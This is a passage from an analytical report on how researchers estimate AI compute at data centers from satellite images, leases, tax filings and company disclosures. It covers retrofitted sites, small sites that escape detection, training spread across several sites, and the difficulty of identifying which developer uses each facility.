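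Hyperscalers also lease a lot of capacity, and public figures mostly cover individual deals. In March 2026 Microsoft signed for 900 MW at a second Crusoe campus in Abilene, and in June Meta signed for about 1.6 GW at two other Crusoe sites. Each deal is larger than everything CoreWeave had running at the end of 2025. But these are big new campuses with a known tenant, so they are well suited to satellite mapping. Total leased capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the maps miss. The amount leased in buildings with several tenants would be a better guide, but the deals that companies announce are mostly large ones for a whole campus or building.

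### Documents that reveal a tenant's share

Tax-break papers can reveal a tenant because, unlike construction permits, they concern the owner of the equipment rather than the owner of the building. For example, the Fulton County agenda that included X's request also included a project by Edged, a data center developer that was planning three buildings in Atlanta. The authority listed $1.69 billion for the developer's companies and a separate $100 million for a tenant's equipment. The papers name the tenant as Playdo, which had been listed at an earlier stage only as a "To-Be-Named Tenant". They don't show whether Playdo's equipment includes AI chips.

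A dollar amount alone gives only a rough estimate of power capacity. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 million per megawatt for servers and networking, X's $700 million would correspond to 27 MW, about 55% more than the estimate from the chip count. That is still much closer to the chip-based estimate than the 72 MW for the whole building.

These papers exist only where a company asks for a tax break. Mathews reported that critics of the Atlanta deal argued X would have put its equipment there anyway. If they were right and X had never applied, the chips would still be in the building, but analysts would have no public count of them.

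A landlord's financial filings are often the best source for a large lease, because investors want to know where the rent comes from. Core Scientific, for example, leases about 590 MW to CoreWeave at five sites. A tenant's filings tend to be less useful for mapping, because the CoreWeave totals above cover the whole company and can't be divided among its 49 data centers.

A lease can be useful even when it doesn't directly state the power. Measured AI gives the terms on which Nscale rents its Ward County site from Ionic Digital, a former bitcoin miner. The original lease was worth about $1.95 billion over 10.5 years, at $65 per kilowatt per month. Ignoring later rent increases, the calculation is:

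Leased power = $1.95 billion / (10.5 years × 12 months × $65 per kilowatt) = 238 MW

The actual figure in the lease was 234 MW of gross power, which includes cooling, so an analyst still has to convert it to IT power. Dividing by 1.4, the ratio that Measured AI assumes, gives 167 MW. That is enough for about 75,000 GB300 chips at the power per chip that Epoch AI uses in Melbourne, but Nscale had announced about 104,000 for the site. An extension in February 2026 raised the lease to 323 MW, which is almost exactly enough for 104,000 chips under the same assumptions. A more efficient cooling system would also narrow the gap between the estimated and announced chip counts.

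## AI chips in converted and upgraded buildings

Installing AI chips in an existing building is called a retrofit. The owner either converts a building from another use, such as a factory or a bitcoin mine, or upgrades an older data center. Nscale's landlord, which used to mine bitcoin, is one of several mining companies that now lease sites to AI companies.

Retrofits leave analysts with weaker evidence, because the land may have been cleared and the roof built years earlier. If the building already has a grid connection and permitted backup generators, the owner may not need to file the documents that would show analysts its address and size.

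How visible a conversion or upgrade is depends mostly on what the old building lacks. If it can't supply enough power or remove enough heat, the owner has to add equipment, most of it outdoors where satellites can see it.

### xAI's factory in Memphis

Colossus 1, which xAI built in 2024 and has since rented to Anthropic, is in a former factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The appliance maker Electrolux opened the factory in 2012, according to Wikipedia's *Colossus (supercomputer)*. Elon Musk had heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months, so xAI looked for a vacant building instead.

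The conversion took about four months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared on the site. It estimates that 25,000 H100 equivalents were running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, which is 131 days after the road appeared. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* reports xAI's own figure of 122 days.

It isn't clear which dates xAI was counting between. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Marks Its Spot in Memphis* says the system went live on August 8, 122 days after the announcement, but the announcement was only 64 days earlier, on June 5. Counting back 122 days from August 8 gives April 8, which would fit if work started shortly before the road appeared. Either way, an analyst who checked the site every six months could have seen a vacant factory in one image and the world's largest AI data center in the next.

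Local officials kept the location quiet at first. In its June announcement, *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024), the Greater Memphis Chamber mentioned "a former manufacturing facility" and thanked the building's owner, Phoenix Investors, but gave no address. At the press conference, the chamber's president declined to identify the site because of "global security concerns", and some city council members had heard about the project only that day or the night before, according to NPR (2024). The location soon became known. A local newspaper listed Electrolux among the topics of its article on the announcement, *Elon Musk-founded xAI to build 'gigafactory of compute' in Memphis* (Hardiman, 2024).

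Public statements revealed more about the size of Colossus 1 than images did. The chamber called it the world's largest supercomputer in June 2024 but didn't give the number of chips or megawatts. Epoch AI cites Musk's posts on X for the mix of chips. Its other sources include a May 2025 disclosure by the electricity provider and a July 2025 permit for gas turbines, which came ten months after the first 100,000 chips were running.

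The factory's old grid connection couldn't supply a site this large. At the announcement, the head of the Memphis utility had praised the reuse of the factory's "existing utility infrastructure". But Fortune (2025) reported in January that the utility had to schedule a new substation to supply the first 150 MW and was still reviewing a request for another 150 MW. xAI used temporary generators in the meantime. The substation was delivering the first 150 MW by May, according to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025).

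Generators, substations and cooling equipment stand outdoors, so Colossus 1 was fairly easy to follow once analysts knew where to look. A cluster of a few megawatts in the same factory might not have needed a new substation.

Later construction made the estimates less stable. In September 2025, some of the air-cooled chillers were gone, large cooling towers were going up, and a third substation looked finished but unconnected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then raised it back in November, when it expected the substation to be supplying power. It's unclear whether xAI switched off any chips in between.

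### A bitcoin mine in Georgia

AI companies want bitcoin mines because the mines already have large grid connections. Fortune (2025) names Hive, TeraWulf and Galaxy among the mining companies that have moved toward AI. Core Scientific, which leases sites to CoreWeave, has moved further than most.

A cryptocurrency mine can switch to AI without changing its grid connection, although less of the power then reaches the computers. Core Scientific's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Earnings Presentation* (2024) gives the ratio of total power to IT power as about 1.0 for mining and about 1.4 for AI, because AI servers need much more cooling. A connection that supplied 100 MW of mining machines can supply about 70 MW of AI servers. Mining machines can't run AI models, so the site has no AI compute until AI servers are installed.

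Core Scientific's deal with CoreWeave became public in June 2024, but the company didn't say that Dalton, Georgia, was part of it. It said it would provide about 200 MW by modifying "multiple existing, owned sites". It had eight operating data centers in five states at the time, so analysts had a short list of candidates. In November, the company reported moving all its mining machines out of two data centers set aside for AI, again without naming them. By its first-quarter 2025 presentation, Core Scientific (2025) was labeling Dalton a CoreWeave site.

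The Dalton site was a vacant factory when Core Scientific bought it in 2018, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Dalton 1 & 2* (2026). Its later switch from mining to AI looked much like new construction, although Core Scientific (2026) describes the project as a conversion. The company's investor material showed a cleared pad in May 2025. In a satellite image from late August, the new building had most of its roof but no cooling units or generators. All the cooling equipment was in place by February 2026.

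Epoch AI used the cooling equipment to estimate Dalton's power at 28 MW, close to the 30 MW in Core Scientific's filing. It estimates the site's computing capacity at 32,000 H100e, assuming CoreWeave installed Nvidia's B300 chips.

The opening date is more doubtful. Epoch AI counted the site as operational from February 20, 2026, partly on the basis that Core Scientific had announced the site's completion four months earlier. But the company's October *Investor Presentation* (2025) says only that the "precast building" was complete, which probably means the concrete shell. In April 2026, the company still listed delivery as due by the end of June.

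Core Scientific's billing figures also suggest that February was too early. The company was billing CoreWeave for just over 185 MW in mid-March. Its other sites account for all of that:

- Denton, Texas: 132 MW
- Marble, North Carolina: 37 MW
- Austin, Texas: 16.5 MW

The map included CoreWeave's chips at Dalton too early, unless the company was running them there before it began paying for the space. The error is small compared with the 5.2 million H100e on the map at the end of March.

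When complete, this landlord's converted mines at Denton, Marble and Dalton will have 357 MW of IT power, out of about 590 MW leased to CoreWeave. That would be enough for about 410,000 H100e if all three sites used the chips that Epoch AI assumes at Dalton. A second Dalton site, with 145 MW, is entirely new construction.

Researchers could find more conversions by watching known mines. Guidi and colleagues left mines out of their dataset, which is reasonable for a study of hyperscale data centers, but an analyst looking for future AI sites would want to list them separately.

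### Alibaba's new chillers in Zhangbei

Upgrades to older data centers can be harder to spot, since the buildings already have power and cooling. At Zhangbei, northwest of Beijing, though, Alibaba installed new cooling equipment that was visible from above. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* reports that Alibaba opened a large facility in the county in 2016, but doesn't specify whether it is the one with the new cooling equipment.

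Epoch AI's *Data on AI Data Centers* (2026) dates the first new chillers to July 2024, on three of the six buildings. By September 2025 those chillers looked complete and a large substation was connected to transmission lines, so Epoch AI counted the three buildings as running, with 85 MW of IT power.

In late December, the chillers on the other three buildings looked complete too, but there was snow in some of the fan openings. A running chiller blows out warm air that would have melted the snow, so those units were probably idle. The analysts count the last three buildings from January 3, 2026, bringing the total to 169 MW, but that date is a projection. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026), updated in July, still lists the December image as the latest.

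The images show much less about the chips. Epoch AI assumes about 213,000 Nvidia H20s, slower chips designed for the Chinese market, which together equal only 32,000 H100e. If the same 169 MW powered H100s, the estimate would be about 115,000 H100e.

Epoch AI's own estimates vary widely with this assumption. For the three buildings running in December 2025, its *Satellite explorer* shows 66,000 H100e on 85 MW, while the site's main entry has 16,000 on the same power. Epoch AI also assigns all the power to AI servers in both figures. Alibaba, a large cloud company, may have kept ordinary servers in some of the halls, in which case even the lower estimate could be too high.

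### Amazon's buildings without visible fans

Analysts could at least estimate the power at Zhangbei, but they can't do that from above for Amazon's standard cloud buildings, which can hold Trainium chips without any obvious fans outside. Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover these buildings.

The buildings look this way because of how Amazon cools them. Most of the time, Amazon draws in outside air. On the hottest days, it passes that air through a wet, sponge-like material, where evaporation cools it by five to ten degrees. The buildings therefore don't need the rows of chillers that analysts count elsewhere.

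Epoch AI expects this design to become "less and less viable" as chips draw more power in less space. Amazon partly agrees, saying in a description of its own liquid cooling system that air alone is no longer a practical or economical way to cool the newest AI chips.

But liquid can cool the chips without any change to the outside of the building. Amazon developed an in-row heat exchanger, which stands beside the cabinets. Liquid flows over a metal plate on each chip and carries the heat to the exchanger, where fans cool the liquid before it returns. The heat goes into the air of the hall, and the building removes it as before. According to TechRadar, the system supports cabinets of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips without Amazon having to design the data center around them.

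Amazon has been planning to use liquid cooling in older buildings since at least December 2024, when an executive told Bisnow that the company's new components were modular so that it could retrofit existing data centers. Amazon now describes adding the heat exchangers as it installs more AI cabinets. *Amazon's race to 'future-proof' AI data centers for power-hungry new tech* (2026), a press report reposted by technewsforg33ks, cites internal documents from that year saying the exchangers don't require major redesigns of existing data centers.

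An old hall is limited by the total heat it can remove, and that limit doesn't depend much on how concentrated the heat is. A hall that can remove 10 MW of heat could hold 1,000 ordinary cabinets drawing 10 kW each, or 100 AI cabinets drawing 100 kW each. The AI cabinets would leave most of the floor empty, which is wasteful in a new building but may be acceptable in one that Amazon already owns.

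Epoch AI's prediction is therefore more convincing for new buildings than for old ones. The same internal documents describe a new Amazon design, Titus, that supports much wider use of liquid cooling and raises capacity from about 58 MW to 68 MW per site. So Amazon also seems to think its current design will be too limiting, although it is unclear from the reporting whether Titus has more visible cooling equipment.

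At Abilene's ratio of compute to power, the existing buildings' 58 MW could still support about 70,000 H100e. Epoch AI's map is more likely to miss a site of that size than a larger one, although it includes some smaller sites, such as Dalton.

### New chips in an unchanged shell

An owner can also replace old AI chips with newer ones that do more work for the same power. The site's compute then rises while its power and cooling stay level, so even good satellite images would miss the change. Epoch AI's dataset implies these ratios of compute to power:

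| Chip | Site used for the calculation | H100e per MW of IT power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H20 | Alibaba, Zhangbei | 190 |
| H100 | Microsoft, San Antonio (first halls) | 680 |
| B300 | Microsoft, San Antonio (later halls) | 1,150 |
| B200 | CoreWeave, Norway | 1,210 |

These ratios come mainly from chip specifications and Epoch AI's assumptions about overhead, not from measurements at the sites. By these ratios, replacing B200s with newer B300s would slightly lower H100e per megawatt.

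Microsoft could add computing power at the campus in San Antonio, Texas, by replacing its older chips, and nothing outside would have to change as long as the halls could cool the new ones. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft has about 13,000 H100s there on 19 MW, and that it added 12,750 B300s on another 28 MW in March 2026. If Microsoft replaced the H100s with B300s, the 19 MW would support only about 8,700 chips, but the site would gain the computing power of about 9,000 H100 equivalents, or a fifth of its current total.

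It's hard to know how often owners replace old chips with new ones. Those who can't get more power have a good reason to do so. But demand for older chips may still be strong, since Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% that year. While rental prices are high, an owner with spare power would rather keep the old chips and add new ones beside them, as xAI did at Colossus 1.

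When an operator replaces the chips at a mapped site, the map's true coverage falls even though no site is missing. The new chips enter the world total through sales data, while the map still shows the old ones. Checking the site again wouldn't help unless the analysts had new information about the chips inside.

### Which retrofits the 2024 cutoff excludes

Epoch AI's 2024 cutoff for opening dates affects conversions and upgrades differently. A converted factory or mine gets a new opening date when its AI chips start running, so Colossus 1 qualifies even though the building dates from 2012. An upgraded data center may have opened long before 2024, and analysts may be unable to date the upgrade. Zhangbei is on the map, perhaps because analysts could use its new chillers to date the upgrade and estimate the power.

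The cutoff could exclude an older Amazon building with new Trainium chips from the map. Dropping it would let analysts add the building, but they would still need another source for its compute.

Older buildings might hold about 1.5 million H100e, according to a rough calculation from the 403 data centers in the Guidi dataset. These have about 16 GW of total power, or about 13 GW of IT power if cooling and other loads add 20%. The estimate assumes that a tenth of the IT power goes to chips like the B300. The 1.5 million would be a tenth of the 15 million H100e missing from Epoch AI's map at the end of March 2026, assuming a three-month delay between sale and use.

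The true figure could be well above or below this. Some of the 403 sites opened in 2024 or later and may already be on Epoch AI's map, and the dataset leaves out older data centers abroad. The one-tenth share is only an illustration, because neither the images nor the capacity figures show how much of an older data center's power goes to AI chips.

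## Compute spread over many sites

Spreading AI chips over many sites can mislead mapmakers in two ways. Analysts may leave dozens of mid-sized data centers off the map because each one looks too small to matter, which makes the map's total too low. Or they may map every site but count each one separately when the owner runs them as one cluster over fiber-optic cable. The total is then right, but the largest entry understates how much compute a single training run could use.

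### How the visible signs fade with size

Small sites are harder to recognize from above mainly because they need less cooling. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the cooling equipment that ordinary AI data centers of three sizes would need, assuming nobody is trying to hide them.

| IT power | AI compute | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
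| 10 MW | about 10,000 H100e | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants | Very large commercial buildings |
| 1 MW | about 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 0.1 MW | about 100 H100e | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW site stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for the building. The servers fit in roughly 2,000 square meters, about the size of a supermarket. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of cooling towers next to a small building is a strong clue. At 1 MW, cooling no longer distinguishes the site, since many other buildings of that size have the same chillers. At 0.1 MW, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

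Ten megawatts is a rough guide to where recognition gets difficult, but some much larger sites are difficult too. Some of the largest AI data centers, including Abilene, use air-cooled chillers instead of cooling towers, and analysts recognize these sites by their long rows of chillers. A 10 MW site would need only about six chillers that each remove 2 MW of heat, which is a much weaker sign. Amazon's standard cloud buildings, at about 58 MW per site, have no obvious fans at all.

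The limit also depends on heat rather than compute, which is what matters for AI. By Epoch AI's ratios, 10 MW can power about 6,800 H100s, or enough B300s to match the compute of 11,500 H100s. With the Google chips that the analysts assume are in Omaha's third building, the same power would provide the compute of about 14,000 H100s. As chips improve, more compute will fit into an ordinary-looking building.

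Electricity records could help where images don't, because a data center draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10 MW load could also be a paper mill, a chemical plant, a large hospital campus or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 such mines, totaling about 10 GW. People making a public map also can't count on utilities to share the records.

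### A test with an image classifier

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) recognized every sampled data center above 10 MW and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four small sites are too few to show where the limit is. None of them was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range. It might also do better on small sites than this result suggests, because a classifier that recognized half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen.

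Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e relies on this single analysis, and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. Their comparison of cooling equipment makes a limit near 10 MW plausible, but it doesn't enlarge the test.

An analyst needs to know both what share of known data centers a classifier recognizes and how many ordinary buildings it flags by mistake. Even if it wrongly flagged only one warehouse in a thousand, an analyst searching a whole country could have thousands of false leads to check.

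### Sites that are visible but not on the map

A map can miss a data center that is easy to recognize in an image, because somebody first has to look in the right place. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Smaller sites also employ fewer people and attract less press, so analysts get fewer leads about them.

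Then there are the map's own rules. With a US threshold of roughly 100 MW, Epoch AI may leave out a 50 MW data center that any of its analysts could identify in a minute. A simple example shows how quickly such sites can add up. It uses the ratio of compute to power that Epoch AI estimates for CoreWeave's converted site in Dalton:

- Compute per megawatt: 32,239 H100e / 28 MW = about 1,150 H100e
- One 50 MW site: 50 × 1,150 = about 57,500 H100e
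- Thirty such sites: 30 × 57,500 = about 1.7 million H100e

Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest site on the US map, has 1.1 million H100e of compute. Thirty sites that are each too small for the map would together have about 50% more.

Dalton's ratio assumes B300s. If the thirty sites had H100s instead, they would hold only about 1 million H100e, slightly less than Colossus 2. The example also assumes that all the IT power goes to AI servers, which is often false in a building that a cloud company uses for many purposes.

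About 260 of these sites would account for all 15 million H100e missing from the map at the end of March 2026. If they had H100s, it would take about 440. There are probably enough buildings for that, since the Guidi dataset has 403 in the United States alone. But many of those buildings probably contain mostly ordinary servers, so mid-sized sites probably explain only part of the gap.

### Prometheus and the 10 km rule

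Even when sites are on the map, analysts have to decide which buildings to group together. Epoch AI uses a 10 km rule of thumb, but the buildings it groups "may or may not be networked together". The neighboring buildings in one map entry are therefore not necessarily a single cluster of chips.

Meta's Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, shows why analysts need a rule like this. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists 27 existing or planned buildings along the full length of a business park. Eighteen are weatherproof tents, which Meta can put up faster than ordinary buildings. At least four are colocation buildings belonging to QTS or Vantage, and Meta also has its own conventional data center buildings there.

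Most of these buildings would be too small for the US map if they stood alone. The first four tents to open added 103 MW, or about 26 MW each, and each of Vantage's three buildings should add 64 MW. Together, the buildings running at the end of August 2026 had 471 MW of IT power and 536,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects 1,022 MW and about 1.16 million H100e by the third quarter of 2028.

Analysts had to work out separately when each part of the park started running, even with the whole park on one list. For the first tents, they used infrared drone video from August 31, which showed warm roof vents on four tents in a group of six. About 69% of the turbine capacity at the gas plant next door was running, consistent with the 67% of tents that had warm vents. Another twelve tents looked finished at the time but were still waiting for a connection to their power plants.

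Grouping the buildings makes sense here because Meta connects them. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes an extra network layer that joins the separate networks inside the buildings. The chips can typically send about 4.5 times as much data as the links up to that layer can carry. Meta can accept this bottleneck if the chips send much less data to other buildings than they exchange within their own.

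It's less clear that all of Prometheus works as one cluster. In February 2026, Meta wrote that it would connect "tens of thousands of GPUs". At the time, Epoch AI estimated the site at 419,000 H100e, which would be about 170,000 B300 chips. Meta may have been speaking loosely or describing only part of the site, or Epoch AI's estimate may be too high.

The same network layer also connects different regions, with a capacity of 16 to 48 petabits per second for each pair (a petabit is a million gigabits). Meta doesn't give the distances in that description, but Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* reports that the company plans to spread its AI clusters over regions hundreds of kilometers apart. Epoch AI's map would show those regions as separate data centers.

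### How distant sites train one model

Chips that train a model together have to exchange data constantly, so AI developers have long preferred to keep them close to each other. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that a large training run doesn't need a single campus. The method it examines is data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model and works on different training data:

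1. The developer divides each batch of training data between the sites, in proportion to their computing power.
2. Each site runs its part of the batch through its own copy of the model and calculates a gradient, which is a list of small changes to the model's parameters that would improve its performance.
3. The sites exchange their gradients and combine them.
4. Every site makes the same changes to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next batch begins.

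Inside each site, the chips also split up the individual calculations, which takes much more communication. Only the gradients have to travel between sites, so the main question is whether the exchange in step 3 is quick compared with the calculation in step 2.

Epoch AI tested this with a deliberately difficult hypothetical case, a 10 GW cluster of 23 data centers in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power plant with spare capacity, and a 4,800 km fiber network would connect them. The cluster would spend 100 days training a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens (pieces of text). With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, the model would need about 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each.

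The time for one exchange is:

Exchange time = network length × delay per kilometer + gradient size / network capacity

Light in a fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so the travel time is 24 milliseconds. The transmission time is longer. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient for 72 trillion parameters is about 1.15 petabits, which a link carrying 6 petabits per second would send in about 190 milliseconds. The whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, or less than 5% of the time for each update. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. In practice, part of the exchange can happen during the calculation.

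Doubling the length of the network would add only another 24 milliseconds of delay, so a 10 km limit is arbitrary for training. The harder requirement is a network capacity of six petabits per second, 30 times that of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

Epoch AI estimates that the fiber for that capacity would cost about $290 million and the switches $120 million, compared with roughly $90 billion to construct the data center buildings. Meta's stated capacity for links between its regions is about three to eight times what Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster would need. Meta may need some of it for other traffic, but a company of that size could clearly build 6 petabits per second.

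### What the companies have disclosed

Leading developers have already trained models across more than one building or site, though they have published few details. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in multiple data centers, but it isn't clear how many or how far apart they were.

Epoch AI reports that Google trained Gemini 2.5 using data parallelism across several nearby buildings. Based on the likely size of the training run, Epoch AI suspects that Google used two to four buildings with a total facility power between 20 and 200 MW. They might all have been on Google's campus in New Albany. If so, the 10 km rule would put them in one entry and the map wouldn't be misleading.

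OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is a clearer case. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), citing OpenAI, uses it as the example of a model that one developer trained across many sites. An analyst can conclude that OpenAI knows how to train a model this way, but still can't tell which entries on a map to add together.

In November 2025, Microsoft opened its second Fairwater data center, in Atlanta, and connected it to the first, in Wisconsin. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). Light would travel that distance through fiber in about 6 milliseconds, which is negligible if each update takes several seconds.

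Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. The company built a dedicated AI network that also connects its older AI supercomputers, and it added over 120,000 miles of fiber across the United States in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company representative describes "a network of sites supporting that one job".

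Microsoft's announcement doesn't necessarily mean that it has trained one model in Wisconsin and Atlanta at once, and it names no such model. It also describes using the network to assign different kinds of work to different sites, such as training the original model, refining it later and generating artificial training data. Sites that divide work this way can all contribute to one model without exchanging gradients.

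Some evidence suggests that gradient exchange works at this distance. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia tested a strategy similar to Google's on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. That model is about 200 times smaller than the one in Epoch AI's calculation, so the test supports the method but doesn't show that it works at full scale. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) describes Google, Cisco and Marvell all working on networks to join data centers in different regions, which suggests that demand for such links is growing.

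Satellite images can't show which sites share a network, because companies usually bury the fiber. Analysts have to rely on company statements and contracts. Spending on fiber is one clue. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. But a company-wide total doesn't show which data centers the fiber connects.

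### Why the largest site is a poor guide to the largest training run

With the servers assumed in the study, Epoch AI's hypothetical cluster would have about 9.3 million H100e, more than eight times as much as Colossus 2. But under the 10 km rule, Epoch AI's own map would show it as 21 separate data centers, with two pairs of sites combined because their power plants are within about a kilometer of each other. The largest data center, a pair in New Jersey with about 830,000 H100e, would rank third, behind Colossus 2 and Abilene. An analyst who looked only at the top of the ranking would not know that the largest cluster in the world existed.

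The same problem could arise on a smaller scale with existing sites. Epoch AI estimates that Google's largest data center, in Pryor, Oklahoma, has 637,000 H100e. Google's two Nebraska campuses, in Omaha and Papillion, have about 300,000 between them. If Google linked all three, it would have about 940,000 H100e for one run, nearly 50% more than at Pryor alone.

The thirty 50 MW sites could become a single cluster too. The number of operations in a training run is:

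Training compute = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × utilization × time

Epoch AI assumes a 100-day run at 30% utilization, which is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run actually achieves. Under these assumptions, Colossus 2 could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁷ operations. The thirty sites could perform about 8.9 × 10²⁷, though they would need a few extra days to exchange gradients. A map with a 100 MW threshold could therefore leave out every part of a cluster larger than any site it includes.

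Small sites can send and receive less data because they have fewer servers. On Epoch AI's assumptions about network ports, a 50 MW site could handle about 10 petabits per second, while two links of 6 petabits per second need 12. The thirty sites would therefore be a little too slow for the 72-trillion-parameter model. But they have less than a fifth of the compute in Epoch AI's example, so a developer would probably use them to train a smaller model, which has smaller gradients to send.

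Sites without dedicated fiber can save network capacity by exchanging updates less often, a method called DiLoCo. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that each site can process up to 500 batches on its own before the sites combine their changes. This needs about 500 times less network capacity, with only a small loss in performance.

The loss grows with the number of sites, though. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as reducing the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of 6 for 10,000 sites. The same extrapolation gives a factor of about 1.9 for thirty sites. The 1.7 million H100e at these thirty sites would then be equivalent to only about 0.9 million at a single site, which is less than Colossus 2 has. Whether the thirty sites could beat the largest data center therefore depends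 mostly on whether they have fast links.

Epoch AI found that, at the end of 2025, the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. The compute used in these projects was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for leading training runs, but Epoch AI doubted that they could gather enough chips to catch up this decade. For now, the largest site is most likely to be a bad guide to the size of a training run when a big company links several sites with its own fiber.

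Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, is easier to spread over many sites. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Generating the attempts takes a lot of compute, but the sites that do it can use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest one. For INTELLECT-2, a model from Prime Intellect, over 800 separate machines or groups of machines contributed, and generating the attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model. A developer can therefore use scattered sites for a large part of this stage, even if those sites couldn't handle the original training.

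Epoch AI still expects developers to prefer large campuses where they can get the power. Spreading out adds network links that can fail, and building in several states requires several sets of permits. A single campus also leaves room for future training methods that need more communication.

Companies spread compute over several sites mainly to get enough electricity. The largest spare capacity Epoch AI found at any one gas plant was about 800 MW, and requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid took over 55 months. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to use single sites for up to about a gigawatt and to spread clusters of more than 10 GW over several sites. Between those sizes, either choice seems plausible. Microsoft has already linked its Fairwater sites, although the Atlanta site had only 636 MW of IT power in Epoch AI's autumn figures.

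A range would describe a developer's largest possible training run better than the compute at a single site. The low end is the compute at the largest site the developer uses, assuming the buildings there share a network, and the high end is the total for all its sites. The largest possible run is closer to the high end if fast links connect the sites, and probably lower if the sites have different kinds of chips or different owners. Anthropic, for example, uses Amazon's chips in New Carlisle and Nvidia's at Colossus 1, so adding the two would probably overstate the compute it could devote to one run. Analysts need to know which developer uses each site to calculate either end.

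## Users hidden behind landlords, cloud companies and project names

To estimate how much compute an AI developer has, analysts need to know which data centers it uses. But the company using a data center is often the hardest one to identify, because it may have had no part in buying the land, constructing the building or installing the chips. Analysts can know a data center's address, power and chip count without knowing whose AI models run there.

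### From the landowner to the user

Public sources identify most of the companies behind a data center in Vineland, New Jersey.

| Role | Company at Vineland | Where analysts usually find the name |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landowner | DataOne | Property records |
| Developer | DataOne, with Northeast Precast leading construction | Planning applications and building permits |
| Landlord | DataOne | Air-quality permits and financial filings |
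| Chip owner | Nebius | Tax-break papers, the landlord's filings and company announcements |
| Cloud company | Nebius | Company websites and announcements |
| User | Microsoft (likely) | Announcements of cloud contracts and news reports |

Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, says on its website for Vineland residents that DataOne owns and operates the facility and that Nebius, as the tenant, runs the servers. Baxtel's directory entry, *Nebius*, also lists DataOne as the owner. The source for including Microsoft in the table is Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026).

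Other chains involve more companies. Epoch AI's site records, which Globaia (2026) republished in September, include a data center in Chester, Virginia, that once belonged to the bank Capital One. CoreWeave now has chips there. Analysts could identify CoreWeave as the tenant partly because news outlets reported that the data center company Chirisa had borrowed $200 million to fit out the building for it. Epoch AI is only guessing that OpenAI is the user.

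The landlord at Lake Mariner in New York is TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner, which named Core42 as its tenant in announcements to investors. Core42 owns the chips, but Epoch AI considers its parent company, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, the likely user. It isn't certain that all the chips were in use this spring. Epoch AI counts the second building as running from the end of March, but a drone video from May 8 showed no movement in its cooling fans.

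Public records usually lead only as far as the chip owner. A developer needs permits to build, a company that wants a tax break on its equipment has to apply for one, and a landlord with investors may have to tell them about a large lease. A user that rents computing power doesn't have to do any of this, because it just sends its work over a network and pays the cloud company. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent compute from hyperscalers, but that the arrangement for any given data center "is often secret".

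Some data centers may have no single user. Oracle opened its data center in Batam, Indonesia, as a region of its public cloud, so many customers may share the chips. Epoch AI names no user for the site, which could be the most accurate answer.

### How many records name a user

The totals below are from Epoch AI's documentation as of late November 2026. A chip record gives the type and number of chips at a site on a given date, so one site can have several records.

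| Type of record | Total | Chip owner named | User named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sites | 96 | 86 (90%) | 71 (74%) |
| Chip records | 248 | 218 (88%) | 161 (65%) |

Epoch AI therefore lists no user for 25 sites, and at least 15 of those have a named chip owner. These percentages count records rather than compute, so a small site in Atlanta counts as much as Colossus 2. They also don't show how much of a shared site each user has.

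The ten sites without a named chip owner are a harder problem. In the September data, they included Vantage TX1 in San Antonio, Stream Phoenix in Arizona and QTS Richmond 2 in Virginia. Epoch AI named each of these three after its landlord, the last company in the chain that analysts could identify.

### What the confidence labels mean

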